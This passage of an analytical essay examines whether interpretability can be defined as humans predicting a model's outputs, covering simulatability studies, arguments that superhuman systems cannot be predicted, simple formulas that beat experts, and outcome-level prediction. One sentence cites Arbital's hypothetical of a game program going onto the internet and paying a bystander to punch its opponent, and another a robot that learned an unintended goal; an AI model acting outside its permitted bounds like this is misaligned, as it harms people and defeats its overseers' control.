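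### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

A person can also predict a model's answers by doing the task themselves. Suppose a model and a person who has never seen it each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The person's answers therefore match the model's 82% of the time, even though the person knows nothing about the model except that it is usually right.

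Chen and colleagues' results can partly be read this way. The researchers told people to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to fill any gaps from their own knowledge. The models answered an average of 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the related questions, a person who could answer 90% of those correctly would have given the same answer as the model about 71% of the time without reading any explanation.

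One of the researchers' checks suggests that people did use the explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which wouldn't have happened if people had been answering purely from their own knowledge. But an ordinary explanation of a correct answer usually agrees with what the reader already knows, so it is hard to tell whether the prediction came from the explanation or from that knowledge.

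Subtracting a baseline solves only part of this problem, because people can learn about the world as well as the model from an explanation. One of Hong and Roth's participants learned from an explanation that the National School Lunch Program gives eligible students free or cheaper lunches, and used this to predict the model's answer about who is guaranteed lunch at school. The same fact would help anyone trying to answer the question, even if they weren't trying to predict the model, though Hong and Roth may be right to treat such cases as people applying the model's own criterion.

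Researchers can confuse predicting a model's answer with answering the question oneself when they analyze results, even if their instructions separate the two. Hong and Roth told participants to guess the model's answer rather than give their own. Yet when they measured anchoring in the machine judges, they called it clearly undesirable for a judge to repeat a first answer that was wrong. Repeating a wrong answer may be the best way to predict the model, because a model that gets a fact about penguins wrong will probably make the same mistake in the next question.

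Researchers usually pick cases so that the model is wrong half the time, as Hase and Bansal did. Someone who always gave the true answer would then score only 50%. This works less well when the predictor makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as predictors could exceed 70% on such balanced tests while knowing nothing about the model except its task. Researchers can also score predicting the model separately from answering correctly. In a bird-recognition study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) distinguishes choosing the species that the model chose from choosing the correct species, since a participant can do either without the other.

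### Tasks that people find hard

Researchers can also choose a task that people are bad at. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used genuine and fake hotel reviews. People can tell them apart only about 60% of the time, while the study's two models were right 88% and 90% of the time. One model added up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network for text.

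The 173 participants had unusually good access to the models. In sessions of about 90 minutes, they could edit reviews and see how the model's output changed, and they saw its responses to an average of 225 different texts. Some groups also saw highlights showing which words mattered, but the researchers removed these for the test reviews.

Participants correctly predicted the models' outputs only 53–60% of the time, and no explanation significantly improved their accuracy. Someone who ignored the model and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would have matched its output about 58% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. So after an hour and a half, participants predicted the models about as well as people who had never seen them might have.

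Participants in one group still learned which edits would make BERT more likely to classify a review as genuine or fake, even though they couldn't reliably predict its classifications. They had practised with lists of words that a simpler imitation of BERT associated with each kind of review. When they later edited new reviews without those lists, they changed BERT's classification 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations.

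Colin and colleagues had more success with prediction. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. In one experiment, a model sorted photographs of leaves into two plant families. The researchers chose families that people couldn't separate by shape, so that untrained participants would have to pick up the model's strategy from details such as veins and edges. After five practice images, people without heat maps correctly predicted the model's output 70% of the time, and people with the best heat maps reached 83%.

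The same heat maps didn't help people predict a model that often confused red foxes and kit foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know which feature of the ears affects the model's prediction.

The apartment study belongs with these two because its participants estimated prices less accurately than the model did. On average, they would have done better to copy its estimate than to adjust it. Even so, they could predict the version with two weights fairly well because they could see the weights. The film reviews were easy for people to judge, and many of the StrategyQA questions need only general knowledge and a little reasoning. Hase and Bansal don't report how well their students could have judged incomes on their own, so it is unclear how hard that task was.

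When a task is easy, the most informative test cases are usually the model's mistakes, such as a film review that any reader would call positive and the model calls negative. Balanced tests include more of these mistakes. For a system that outperforms people, the most informative cases are the ones where the system is right and a person would have been wrong. Someone could be very good at predicting a film-review model's mistakes and still have no idea why a much stronger system made a good decision.

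The hotel-review and leaf studies include cases of that kind, but they compared the models with untrained people, not experts, and neither involved a system that beats every human specialist, as the chess program AlphaZero does. The conditions were also restrictive. Participants in the leaf study spent five to eight minutes on it, and those in the hotel-review study had to predict even the simple word-counting model without its weights in front of them. With a full list of weights and a calculator, they could have worked out its verdict exactly. Neither study tested how well experts could predict a system that outperforms all of them if they had months to study it and any aids they wanted.

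## Does the prediction definition rule out every system that outperforms people?

Suppose someone always knew which move a champion chess program was about to play. They could enter a tournament, play those moves and do as well as the program. No person plays chess that well, so it seems that nobody can have this ability. The same reasoning appears to show that no system that outperforms people is interpretable under the prediction definition:

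1. If a system is interpretable, a person can consistently predict its outputs.
2. Anyone who can predict the outputs can give the same outputs themselves.
3. Anyone who gives the same outputs does as well at the task as the system.
4. A superhuman system does better at the task than any person.
5. So no superhuman system is interpretable.

"Superhuman" here means better at a given task than any person working under stated conditions of time and aids. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long multiplication if people have to do it in their heads. Whether the prediction definition rules out every superhuman system depends on how consistent the predictions must be, and on whether people make them under the same conditions in which they compete with the system.

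### A story nobody could write

The idea began as a problem for novelists. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as saying he never wrote the sequel he considered important, which was about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried a similar story, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to invent everything a character does, so the character can't have a cleverer plan than the author can think of.

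Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its article *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea from characters to machines. Where perfect play is not possible, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 3.5 to 2.5 according to *Chess and Informatics*. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did. So anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help, though they may become more confident that it will win.

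*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can "precisely and consistently" predict the system's specific actions, which is close to Molnar's wording.

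Barnett's online essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* applies the argument to interpretability directly. Barnett starts from Lipton's simulatability, which requires a person to step through the model's calculation in reasonable time, and concludes that a simulatable model must be at human level or below. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations of a game and favours moves that tend to turn out well. If a powerful program of this kind were simulatable, he writes, a human could beat it by simulating it. (Strictly, they could only equal it, since they would be playing the same moves.)

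Lipton doesn't spell out the copying argument, and his warning about objections to black boxes covers both models that match people and models that surpass them. The five steps above cover only models that surpass people, because there is no contradiction in predicting a system that is only as good as you are. Lipton's example is medicine, where building transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might hold back longer-term improvements in health care. He wants people to check, before giving up accuracy, that they have a good reason to demand transparency and aren't just giving in to an institution's bias against new methods.

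Yampolskiy accepts the conclusion as a fact about AI and infers that nobody can ever make it 100% safe. Barnett thinks the definition is at fault, since people do understand how tree search works, and proposes the weaker notion of theory simulatability instead. If the argument is sound, Barnett's response seems better, because a definition of interpretability that no superhuman system could meet would not help distinguish between such systems.

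### Ninety questions in a hundred

Yampolskiy concedes that people may still predict a superintelligence better than chance. None of these writers calculates how much better, but simple arithmetic gives a limit for tasks in which every answer is right or wrong.

Let a be the system's accuracy, and h the best accuracy that any person can reach under the same conditions. Suppose a person correctly predicts a share s of the system's outputs, and then submits those predictions as their own answers. The system is wrong on a share 1 − a of the questions. At worst, all of those mistakes fall among the outputs that the person predicted correctly, so the person's accuracy is at least:

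s − (1 − a) = a + s − 1

No person can do better than h, so a + s − 1 ≤ h, which rearranges to:

s ≤ 1 − (a − h)

Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the best person answers 85. If someone could predict 93 of the system's answers, they could give those answers themselves. At most five would be wrong, so they would get at least 88 right, more than the best person can. Predicting 90 creates no contradiction, because as few as 85 of those answers might be right. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. In this kind of task, the smallest possible share of surprising answers equals the difference in accuracy, which here is 10%.

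The argument limits how accurately people can predict a superhuman system, but it doesn't reduce their accuracy to zero. Molnar defines interpretability as "the degree to which" a person can predict the model, and 90% is a high degree. It is also higher than most of the scores in the studies described earlier, which used far weaker models.

But a person at the limit, who matches 90 of the system's answers while getting only 85 right, must predict all five of its mistakes. The ten answers they fail to predict are all ones that the system gets right and they get wrong, and these account for its entire advantage over them.

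A person can also get close to the limit by doing the task, without knowing anything about the system. The third column below shows how often the best person would agree with the system on yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

| System's accuracy | Best person's accuracy | Agreement if the person just does the task | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 58% | 70% |
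| 95% | 85% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 60% | 59.8% | 61% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The difference between the last two columns is 2h(1 − a), which approaches zero as the system's accuracy approaches 100%, because predicting a system that is never wrong is the same as answering correctly. The difference can also disappear for a less accurate system. If the person also misses the five questions that the 95% system misses, the two agree 90% of the time, and the person has reached the limit without knowing anything about the system.

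This is a more serious problem for the prediction definition than the limit itself. When a system is nearly perfect and people are not, people's scores at predicting it mostly measure how good they are at the task. Even the best possible explanation of the system in the third row could raise those scores by barely one percentage point, unless it also made people better at the task.

The first row roughly fits the hotel-review study. If 60% was the best a person could do, participants could have predicted up to 70% of the better model's outputs. They predicted at most 60%, so the exclusion argument doesn't explain why they did so badly.

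Balanced tests, in which the model is wrong half the time, can also be misleading here. The person at the limit in the second row predicts all of the system's mistakes and 85 of its 95 correct answers. They would score about 95% on a balanced test, even though they can't predict any of the 10 correct answers that make the system superhuman.

### Forty moves in a row

Chess is different because the result of a game depends on all its moves together. Suppose someone predicts each of a program's moves with 95% accuracy, and the program makes 40 moves in a game. If the predictions are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average, they would get two moves wrong per game. To predict every move in half of all games, they would need about 98.3% accuracy on each move.

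The independence assumption is unrealistic. Some moves are easy to predict, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece, and the errors probably cluster in complicated games, which would leave more games with no errors. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a single bad move can lose a game. Someone who predicted 38 of the program's 40 moves in each game but blundered on the other two could lose nearly every time.

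The limit on right-or-wrong tasks therefore doesn't apply to individual chess moves. A person might predict 95% of a superhuman program's moves and still play chess badly. The program would then be highly predictable move by move, but the same person would rarely predict a whole game correctly. Molnar's word "consistently" could refer to either moves or whole games. A patient whose doctor follows a 40-step treatment plan would presumably want to count whole plans.

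The two wrong predictions might also do no harm. Often several moves are equally good, and a person who plays a different one loses nothing. Two flawless players could disagree about a quarter of their moves and draw every game. So even when nobody can predict a system, some of its surprising choices may be arbitrary and unrelated to its superior skill.

### Time, paper and noughts and crosses

Arbital limits Vinge's principle to domains "complicated enough that perfect play is not possible", which excludes noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player of that game can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The argument therefore has no superhuman play to exclude, as long as the program stays inside the game. As an example of a program going outside it, Arbital describes one that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander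 $20,000 to punch its opponent.

However, the condition needs rewording, because it should depend on whether the predictor can play perfectly. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but not chess, so nobody could predict the moves of the exhaustive chess program described earlier, even though it would play perfectly on a large enough computer.

Vinge's principle is also about prediction "without machine aid". In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader asks whether people could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all of its computations on paper. The reader admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, but concludes that the principle applies to Deep Blue only if there are time constraints.

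A person who has enough time to predict a program's moves can also play as well as the program in that time. If a program examines 100 million positions before it moves, and a person can work through one position a second, the person needs more than three years to predict each move. Given that long, they could play exactly as well as the program, so it would no longer be superhuman under those conditions. Given three minutes, they can neither predict the program nor equal it.

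The argument that the prediction definition excludes every system that outperforms people works only if people predict the system's answers under the same conditions in which they compete with it. Suppose experts can predict a system's answers when they have an hour, a diagram and a calculator, but the system beats them when they have one minute and no calculator. Researchers could then correctly call the system both interpretable and superhuman. Confusion arises when people state a time limit for only one of the two tasks, and most definitions of interpretability don't mention conditions.

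A clerk would need a long day to work out the lender's 3,000-feature score by hand for one applicant. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day, it would need 1,000 clerks. The software handles far more applications than a person could, but a person could work out any one of its decisions, and an auditor could check 20 of them in about a month. Many useful systems outperform people only in volume.

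Physical tasks show more directly that predicting an output doesn't always mean being able to copy it. Someone may know exactly where a table-tennis robot will return the ball and still be unable to hit it there. The second step of the argument is safest when the output is information, such as a chess move, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer, because saying what the output will be is the same as producing it.

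A system can also be hard to predict without outperforming people. Arbital notes that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the space of possibilities that they find difficult. It suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things can be read this way. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine for every program whether it will produce a particular output. The theorem applies to programs however capable they are, and it doesn't rule out predicting a particular program's output, such as Dana's loan score.

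### Formulas that beat experts

The exceptions to the argument so far outperform people only in speed or under unequal conditions. Psychologists have also known since the 1950s of systems that give better answers than experts, case by case, and whose answers a person can work out by hand.

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of making a prediction from a set of facts about someone. The clinical method relies on a person's informal judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that the mechanical method was almost always as good as or better than the clinical method.

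Meehl had made the case in a book in 1954. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula, a weighted sum, doesn't need the best weights. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past data, but Dawes gave every feature the same weight, after converting the features to a common scale so that a test score in the hundreds didn't outweigh a grade average of 3.7.

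In one study, the University of Oregon's psychology department wanted to know which of its graduate students would impress the faculty. The facts were each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later opinions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fitted weights reached 0.38 and equal weights 0.48. (The committee's figure is shaky, since only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings.) Dawes reports similar results for other tasks:

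| What the judges predicted | Judges' average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

To be superhuman, a formula has to beat every judge, not just the average one. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who judged the patients, five did better than equal weights, though none did better than fitted weights. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would fail within three years and were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone were right 80% of the time, but nine of the officers did better.

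The Illinois grades are the clearest case. Eighty graduate students each predicted the grades of the same 90 students from ten facts, and the equal-weight formula beat all 80 of them. A person can work out the formula's answer by hand in a couple of minutes by adding up ten numbers. The judges were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the formula would beat experts.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in at least half they had no substantial advantage. The typical formula is therefore a little better than the typical expert, and only some formulas are better than everyone.

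Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing which variables to look at but bad at combining them, a step he describes as knowing how to add. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors described features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the doctors' descriptions did.

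People also apply their own policies inconsistently. When researchers fitted a weighted sum to imitate a judge, the imitation usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did. For the Illinois judges, the average correlation with outcomes was 0.33, compared with 0.50 for their imitations. Contrary to the exclusion argument, an imperfect copy can outperform the original, because a + s − 1 is only the *minimum* a copier can score. The copier scores higher than the original if what it fails to copy is mostly mistakes. Consistency may not fully explain the improvement, because Dawes found that random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the imitations.

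More recent evidence of inconsistency comes from bail decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They imitated each magistrate with a small decision tree, no more than five questions deep. They set aside the 2–33% of each magistrate's cases that no good tree could explain, and for 17 magistrates the trees reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. But in matched sets of similar cases, a magistrate gave the same ruling only 76% of the time, and different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

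Some of this variation may have been justified. When the researchers read the records for a sample of the unexplained cases, they always found an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or a detail missing from the dataset. A rule that ignores such details will be more consistent than a magistrate, but it will get some kinds of cases wrong every time.

### A bail rule with two facts

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a rule simple enough to apply mentally could still do better than judges. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or to set bail, which many defendants can't afford. In the jurisdiction the researchers studied, the only legally relevant risk was that the defendant would fail to return to court.

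One rule for bail decisions was built from 165,000 cases involving non-violent offences. It uses two of the 64 facts recorded about each case: the defendant's age and the number of court dates they have missed. Defendants get 3 points if they are 18–20, 2 if they are 21–30, 1 if they are 31–50 and none if they are older. One missed court date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The judge releases anyone with 3 points or fewer without bail. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date has 1 + 2 = 3 points and is released. A 25-year-old with the same record has 2 + 2 = 4 points and needs bail.

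The judges had released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79%, with 13.0% missing a date. The rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used all 64 facts. For nearly every judge with at least 1,000 cases, some statistical rule would have released more people with fewer missed dates.

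These are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judges may also have noticed things in court that the data don't include. The researchers checked this by estimating the rule's results separately from each judge's cases. The estimates stayed at around 12–14%, even for judges who already agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where most of the outcomes were known.

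Simple rules don't always do this well. On 21 other datasets, rules with up to five features averaged 0.87 on the ranking scale used for the pneumonia models, while random forests averaged 0.92. The bail rule still appears to contradict the exclusion argument, because it outperforms nearly all the judges and anyone who has read the previous paragraphs can predict every decision it makes.

### Once people hold the rule

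Whether the bail rule is a counterexample depends on what counts as an aid. If the judges must decide without the rule, it outperforms them, and anyone who has the rule can still predict its decisions perfectly. But then the person predicting has an aid that the judges lack, and the argument never ruled that out. If the judges may use the rule, any of them can do exactly as well as it does, so it is no longer superhuman.

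For a rule this short, it seems more natural to say that the judge has become better at the job than that the judge is using an aid. A judge could memorise the points in a minute, and nobody says that a person who has learned their times tables is using an aid when they multiply. Perhaps no judge could have matched the rule before the researchers worked it out, but every judge could afterwards, even though the rule itself hadn't changed.

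The argument therefore establishes less than its conclusion suggests. It shows that nobody can fully predict a system that outperforms them at the same time and under the same conditions, on a task that requires only giving the answer. A system that outperforms people today could still become predictable to them, because a good enough explanation may let them catch up with it. In the arithmetic above, the best human accuracy, h, is not a constant, because an explanation that lets people predict 97% of the answers of a system that is 95% accurate must also raise h to at least 92%.

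That would be a good outcome for Lipton's doctors. If a hospital could teach its staff a model's whole method, they would become better doctors and the model would no longer outperform them. It would be strange to count this against the model's interpretability.

People who could copy a system don't always do so. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because the formula made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. When he proposed a points system for cutting fellowships at his own university, he was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". A judge who knows the bail rule but overrides it whenever a defendant seems trustworthy may still do worse than the rule. The third step of the argument shows only what a predictor could achieve, so a system can continue to outperform people who understand it perfectly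 but don't trust it.

The formulas are easy to hold in mind because their advantage comes from adding up a few relevant facts the same way every time. Even a correlation of 0.60 leaves most of the variation in students' grades unexplained, so the formulas that outperformed the experts were themselves mediocre predictors. Deep Blue's advantage came from calculation, and a player who has read every line of its code still can't do that calculation in the time a game allows. The outcome is much less clear for a system that relies on concepts a person could learn but hasn't yet, because the best human accuracy at predicting it might rise a long way before leveling off.

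## What weaker kinds of prediction could a definition ask for?

A person who could predict a superhuman system's exact outputs, under the same conditions as its human competitors, could do as well as the system, so the system would not be superhuman. A definition could avoid this contradiction by giving people far more time to work out an output, or by asking them to predict something less specific, such as who will win a game or what the system will never do.

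### A few hours of study, then a blank sheet

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* gives people more time to simulate an algorithm. Barnett uses "decision simulatability" for the ability to step through an algorithm and reach the same output for any input. For "theory simulatability", a person must study the algorithm for a few hours, hand back the material, and then operate the algorithm with a pen, blank paper and as much time as they need.

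Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which has only a few steps to remember. From the current position, the program follows the moves that have done best so far until it reaches a new position. It plays the game out from there, at random in the simplest version, and records the result for every move along the way. After thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Someone who remembers this could do it on paper, rolling dice for the random moves. They might choose a different move from the program, because the dice won't match its random numbers. So passing Barnett's test means being able to follow the program's procedure, which is slightly different from being able to predict its move.

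Without the blank sheet, any neural network would pass, because running one is mostly multiplication and addition. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), plus some that depend on the length of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts two, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 440 years for one token and about 89,000 years for a 200-token answer. But theory simulatability sets no time limit, so a person with a printout of the weights would pass.

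weights.press' *The Chinese Room* gives instructions for doing this with GPT-1, an early OpenAI model whose 117 million parameters fill 80 printed volumes. The reader looks up 768 numbers for each token of the input and puts them through twelve rounds of the same steps. The result is a score for each of 40,478 possible next tokens, and the highest score wins. This takes about 116 million multiplications. At the booklet's pace of one every five seconds, eight hours a day, the reader would need about 20,000 days, or 55 years without a day off. (The booklet says 201 days, which is an arithmetic slip.) At the end, the reader has predicted the model's output exactly, but the booklet tells them, "You understand nothing about why this word is correct."

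The rules fill only about ten pages, so a diligent person could learn them in a few hours. Without the 80 volumes, they would know how to multiply the numbers but have none to multiply. This is why Barnett removes the weights. Many modern game programs fail his test for the same reason. AlphaZero and recent versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions, and a person could learn the search but not the network.

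In the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, readers pointed out that training is an algorithm too, so someone with the training data and the network's starting parameters could retrain it by hand and then run it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^15 years at one operation a second, but the test has no time limit. Barnett replied that the person would have to memorise the data and starting parameters as well. If someone handed them over during the test, he said, that would show only that the training procedure was transparent. He added that he hadn't meant the definition to be precise, and that "practically simulatable" might be a better name.

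One commenter suggested that the real issue was compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a short description. Barnett agreed that the ideas were similar. But a short description may exist without anyone having found it. A million digits of pi look random to someone who doesn't recognise them, although a few lines of code can generate them. Similarly, a network might follow a simple rule that nobody has extracted. The network would fail Barnett's test until somebody published the rule, just as judges couldn't apply the bail rule until researchers had worked it out.

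### A telephone directory fails

This test is easy to pass for the perfect chess program, because the program's description is one paragraph long. But someone who passes still can't say what the program would play in a given position, so the test no longer measures prediction in any practical sense.

A program that stores ten million names and telephone numbers outperforms everyone at giving people's numbers from memory. It finds the name and reads out the number next to it. After a few hours of study, a person would understand this method completely but might remember only a few hundred of the numbers, so they would fail almost every question if they had to answer from memory.

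Lipton suggests that simulatability might split into two kinds, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work needed to make a single prediction. The distinction helps explain these results. Barnett drops the limit on work but keeps a strict limit on size.

| System | What a person has to remember | Work for one output, with everything to hand | Barnett's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature loan score | Three weights and a cut-off | Seconds | Passes |
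| Perfect chess program | One paragraph | Over 10^90 years | Passes |
| Telephone directory | Ten million entries | About a minute | Fails |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | Seven billion numbers | Over 400 years per token | Fails |

The directory matters because part of a language model's ability comes from knowing many facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses experiments on models trained on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, to estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could then hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model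 would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

If an average fact takes 50 bits, 14 billion bits is enough for 280 million facts. At one fact every ten seconds, a person would learn 1,440 in four hours and would need 89 years without sleep to learn them all. A better explanation wouldn't help much, because a person can't work out the capital of Mongolia from the capital of France. A system that outperforms people because it knows more facts will fail Barnett's test however clearly researchers describe it.

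One possible fix is to let people keep any table whose entries have a plain meaning, and take away only the numbers that mean nothing to them. The directory would then pass, and an ordinary neural network would still fail. But this adds Lipton's decomposability to the definition, and somebody would have to decide which entries have a plain meaning.

Barnett would also like researchers to train networks to stay close to something a person can learn. He describes a method by Wu and colleagues, who repeatedly fit a decision tree to a network's outputs during training and penalise the network according to the average number of yes-or-no questions the tree needs. The finished networks agreed with their trees on about 85–90% of test cases. A commenter asked about the rest, and Barnett said he had no good answer. This is a serious gap for a superhuman system, because if a network is more accurate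 than its tree, its whole advantage comes from cases where they disagree. Someone who had memorised the tree could predict most of the network's outputs without knowing anything about what made it more accurate.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The other way to weaken the definition is to ask people to predict the outcome instead of each choice. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's description of Vingean uncertainty, in which people become less confident about a capable system's exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue.

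Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you assign a probability to every legal move. You can do this honestly even if you know little about chess. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance, exactly one in 20 of those moves will happen. A better player would give high probabilities to a few moves and low ones to the rest.

RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you thought there was a 30% chance that Deep Blue would move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30% of the time. You therefore make the same forecast for both programs' next move in any position. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, which is worse at chess than you are because it only sometimes plays the move you think best, whereas you always would.

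The programs differ in what you can infer from a surprising move. Suppose you give a total probability of 5% on each turn to moves that look like blunders, in case you have missed something. If your forecasts are accurate and the surprises are independent, each program will make at least one such move in about 87% of 40-move games. If RandomBlue leaves its queen where you can take it, you can probably take it safely, but if Deep Blue does the same, its search has probably found something you overlooked.

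Your opinion about the result doesn't follow from your opinions about the moves, even though the moves determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that people know the rules of chess but can't work out all the consequences, so a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence of a consequence they didn't know about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard decision theory can't account for this, because it assumes that reasoners already know everything that follows logically from what they know. If such a reasoner learned that Deep Blue will play the best move, it would also know which move that is.

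*Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an everyday version. A friend in an unfamiliar city offers to drive you to the airport. You can predict that you will get there without being able to predict any of the turns, or even knowing where in the city you are starting from. To make this prediction, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

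A definition based on predicting outcomes would not exclude superhuman systems. If anything, it would favour them, because the stronger a chess program is, the easier it is to predict that it will win. An amateur who bet that Stockfish 17 would beat them would almost never lose the bet. But they would make the same bet about a grandmaster or any other strong program, because they only need to know that their opponent is good at chess.

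The same problem appears in tasks with right and wrong answers. If a system is 99% accurate, anyone can be right 99% of the time about whether it will succeed by always predicting that it will. As systems approach perfect accuracy, predicting their success becomes too easy to test anything.

Predicting which cases will go wrong requires knowing more than a system's average performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One tends to fail on winding roads and another in fog, while two have no simple pattern of failure. A passenger who knows that a car tends to fail on winding roads can refuse a trip through the mountains but accept one on a straight road, without predicting how the car will steer. The paper argues that predicting every step may even be undesirable, since people want AI to produce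 things they couldn't have produced themselves.

The paper treats this as a separate field from interpretability, which seems right. A passenger may know from experience that the car fails on winding roads without knowing why, so their prediction might stop working after a software update, like a broker's guess that everyone who works at a certain warehouse will be refused a loan.

### When nobody wrote down the goal

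Forecasts about Deep Blue are easy partly because everyone knows its goal. The rules of chess define winning, and its programmers designed it to win. If you didn't know whether a friend was driving you to the airport or to a birthday party, knowing that they drove well wouldn't help you predict where you would end up.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can assume they know an advanced AI's goal. They consider three views of what a system's goal is. If the goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, then using it to predict behaviour is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, people may not know what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, and start painting the ground if given red paint. If engineers built the goal in directly, it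 could be used to make predictions, but they consider this a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to become very capable.

The charge of circularity is too strong. People can observe what rabbits eat this week and predict by ordinary induction what the rabbits will eat next week. Prediction becomes difficult when conditions change, as the robot example shows.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much observers can infer about a system's decisions in new settings. It assumes that the system chooses the option that is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where people have observed it. A system is strongly predictable in a new setting if observers can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if they can rule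 out at least one.

In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40% of the patients seen so far, and treatment B works for 60%. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that controls their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the existing observations equally well:

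| Internal model | A works, new patients | B works, new patients | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers couldn't tell which model the system had learned, however long they watched it treat the original patients, so they couldn't rule out either choice. They are more likely to be able to rule one out if the new condition was already common among those patients, or if they have observed the system in several different settings. If the system has information only that something has changed, and not how, observers can never rule out any decision.

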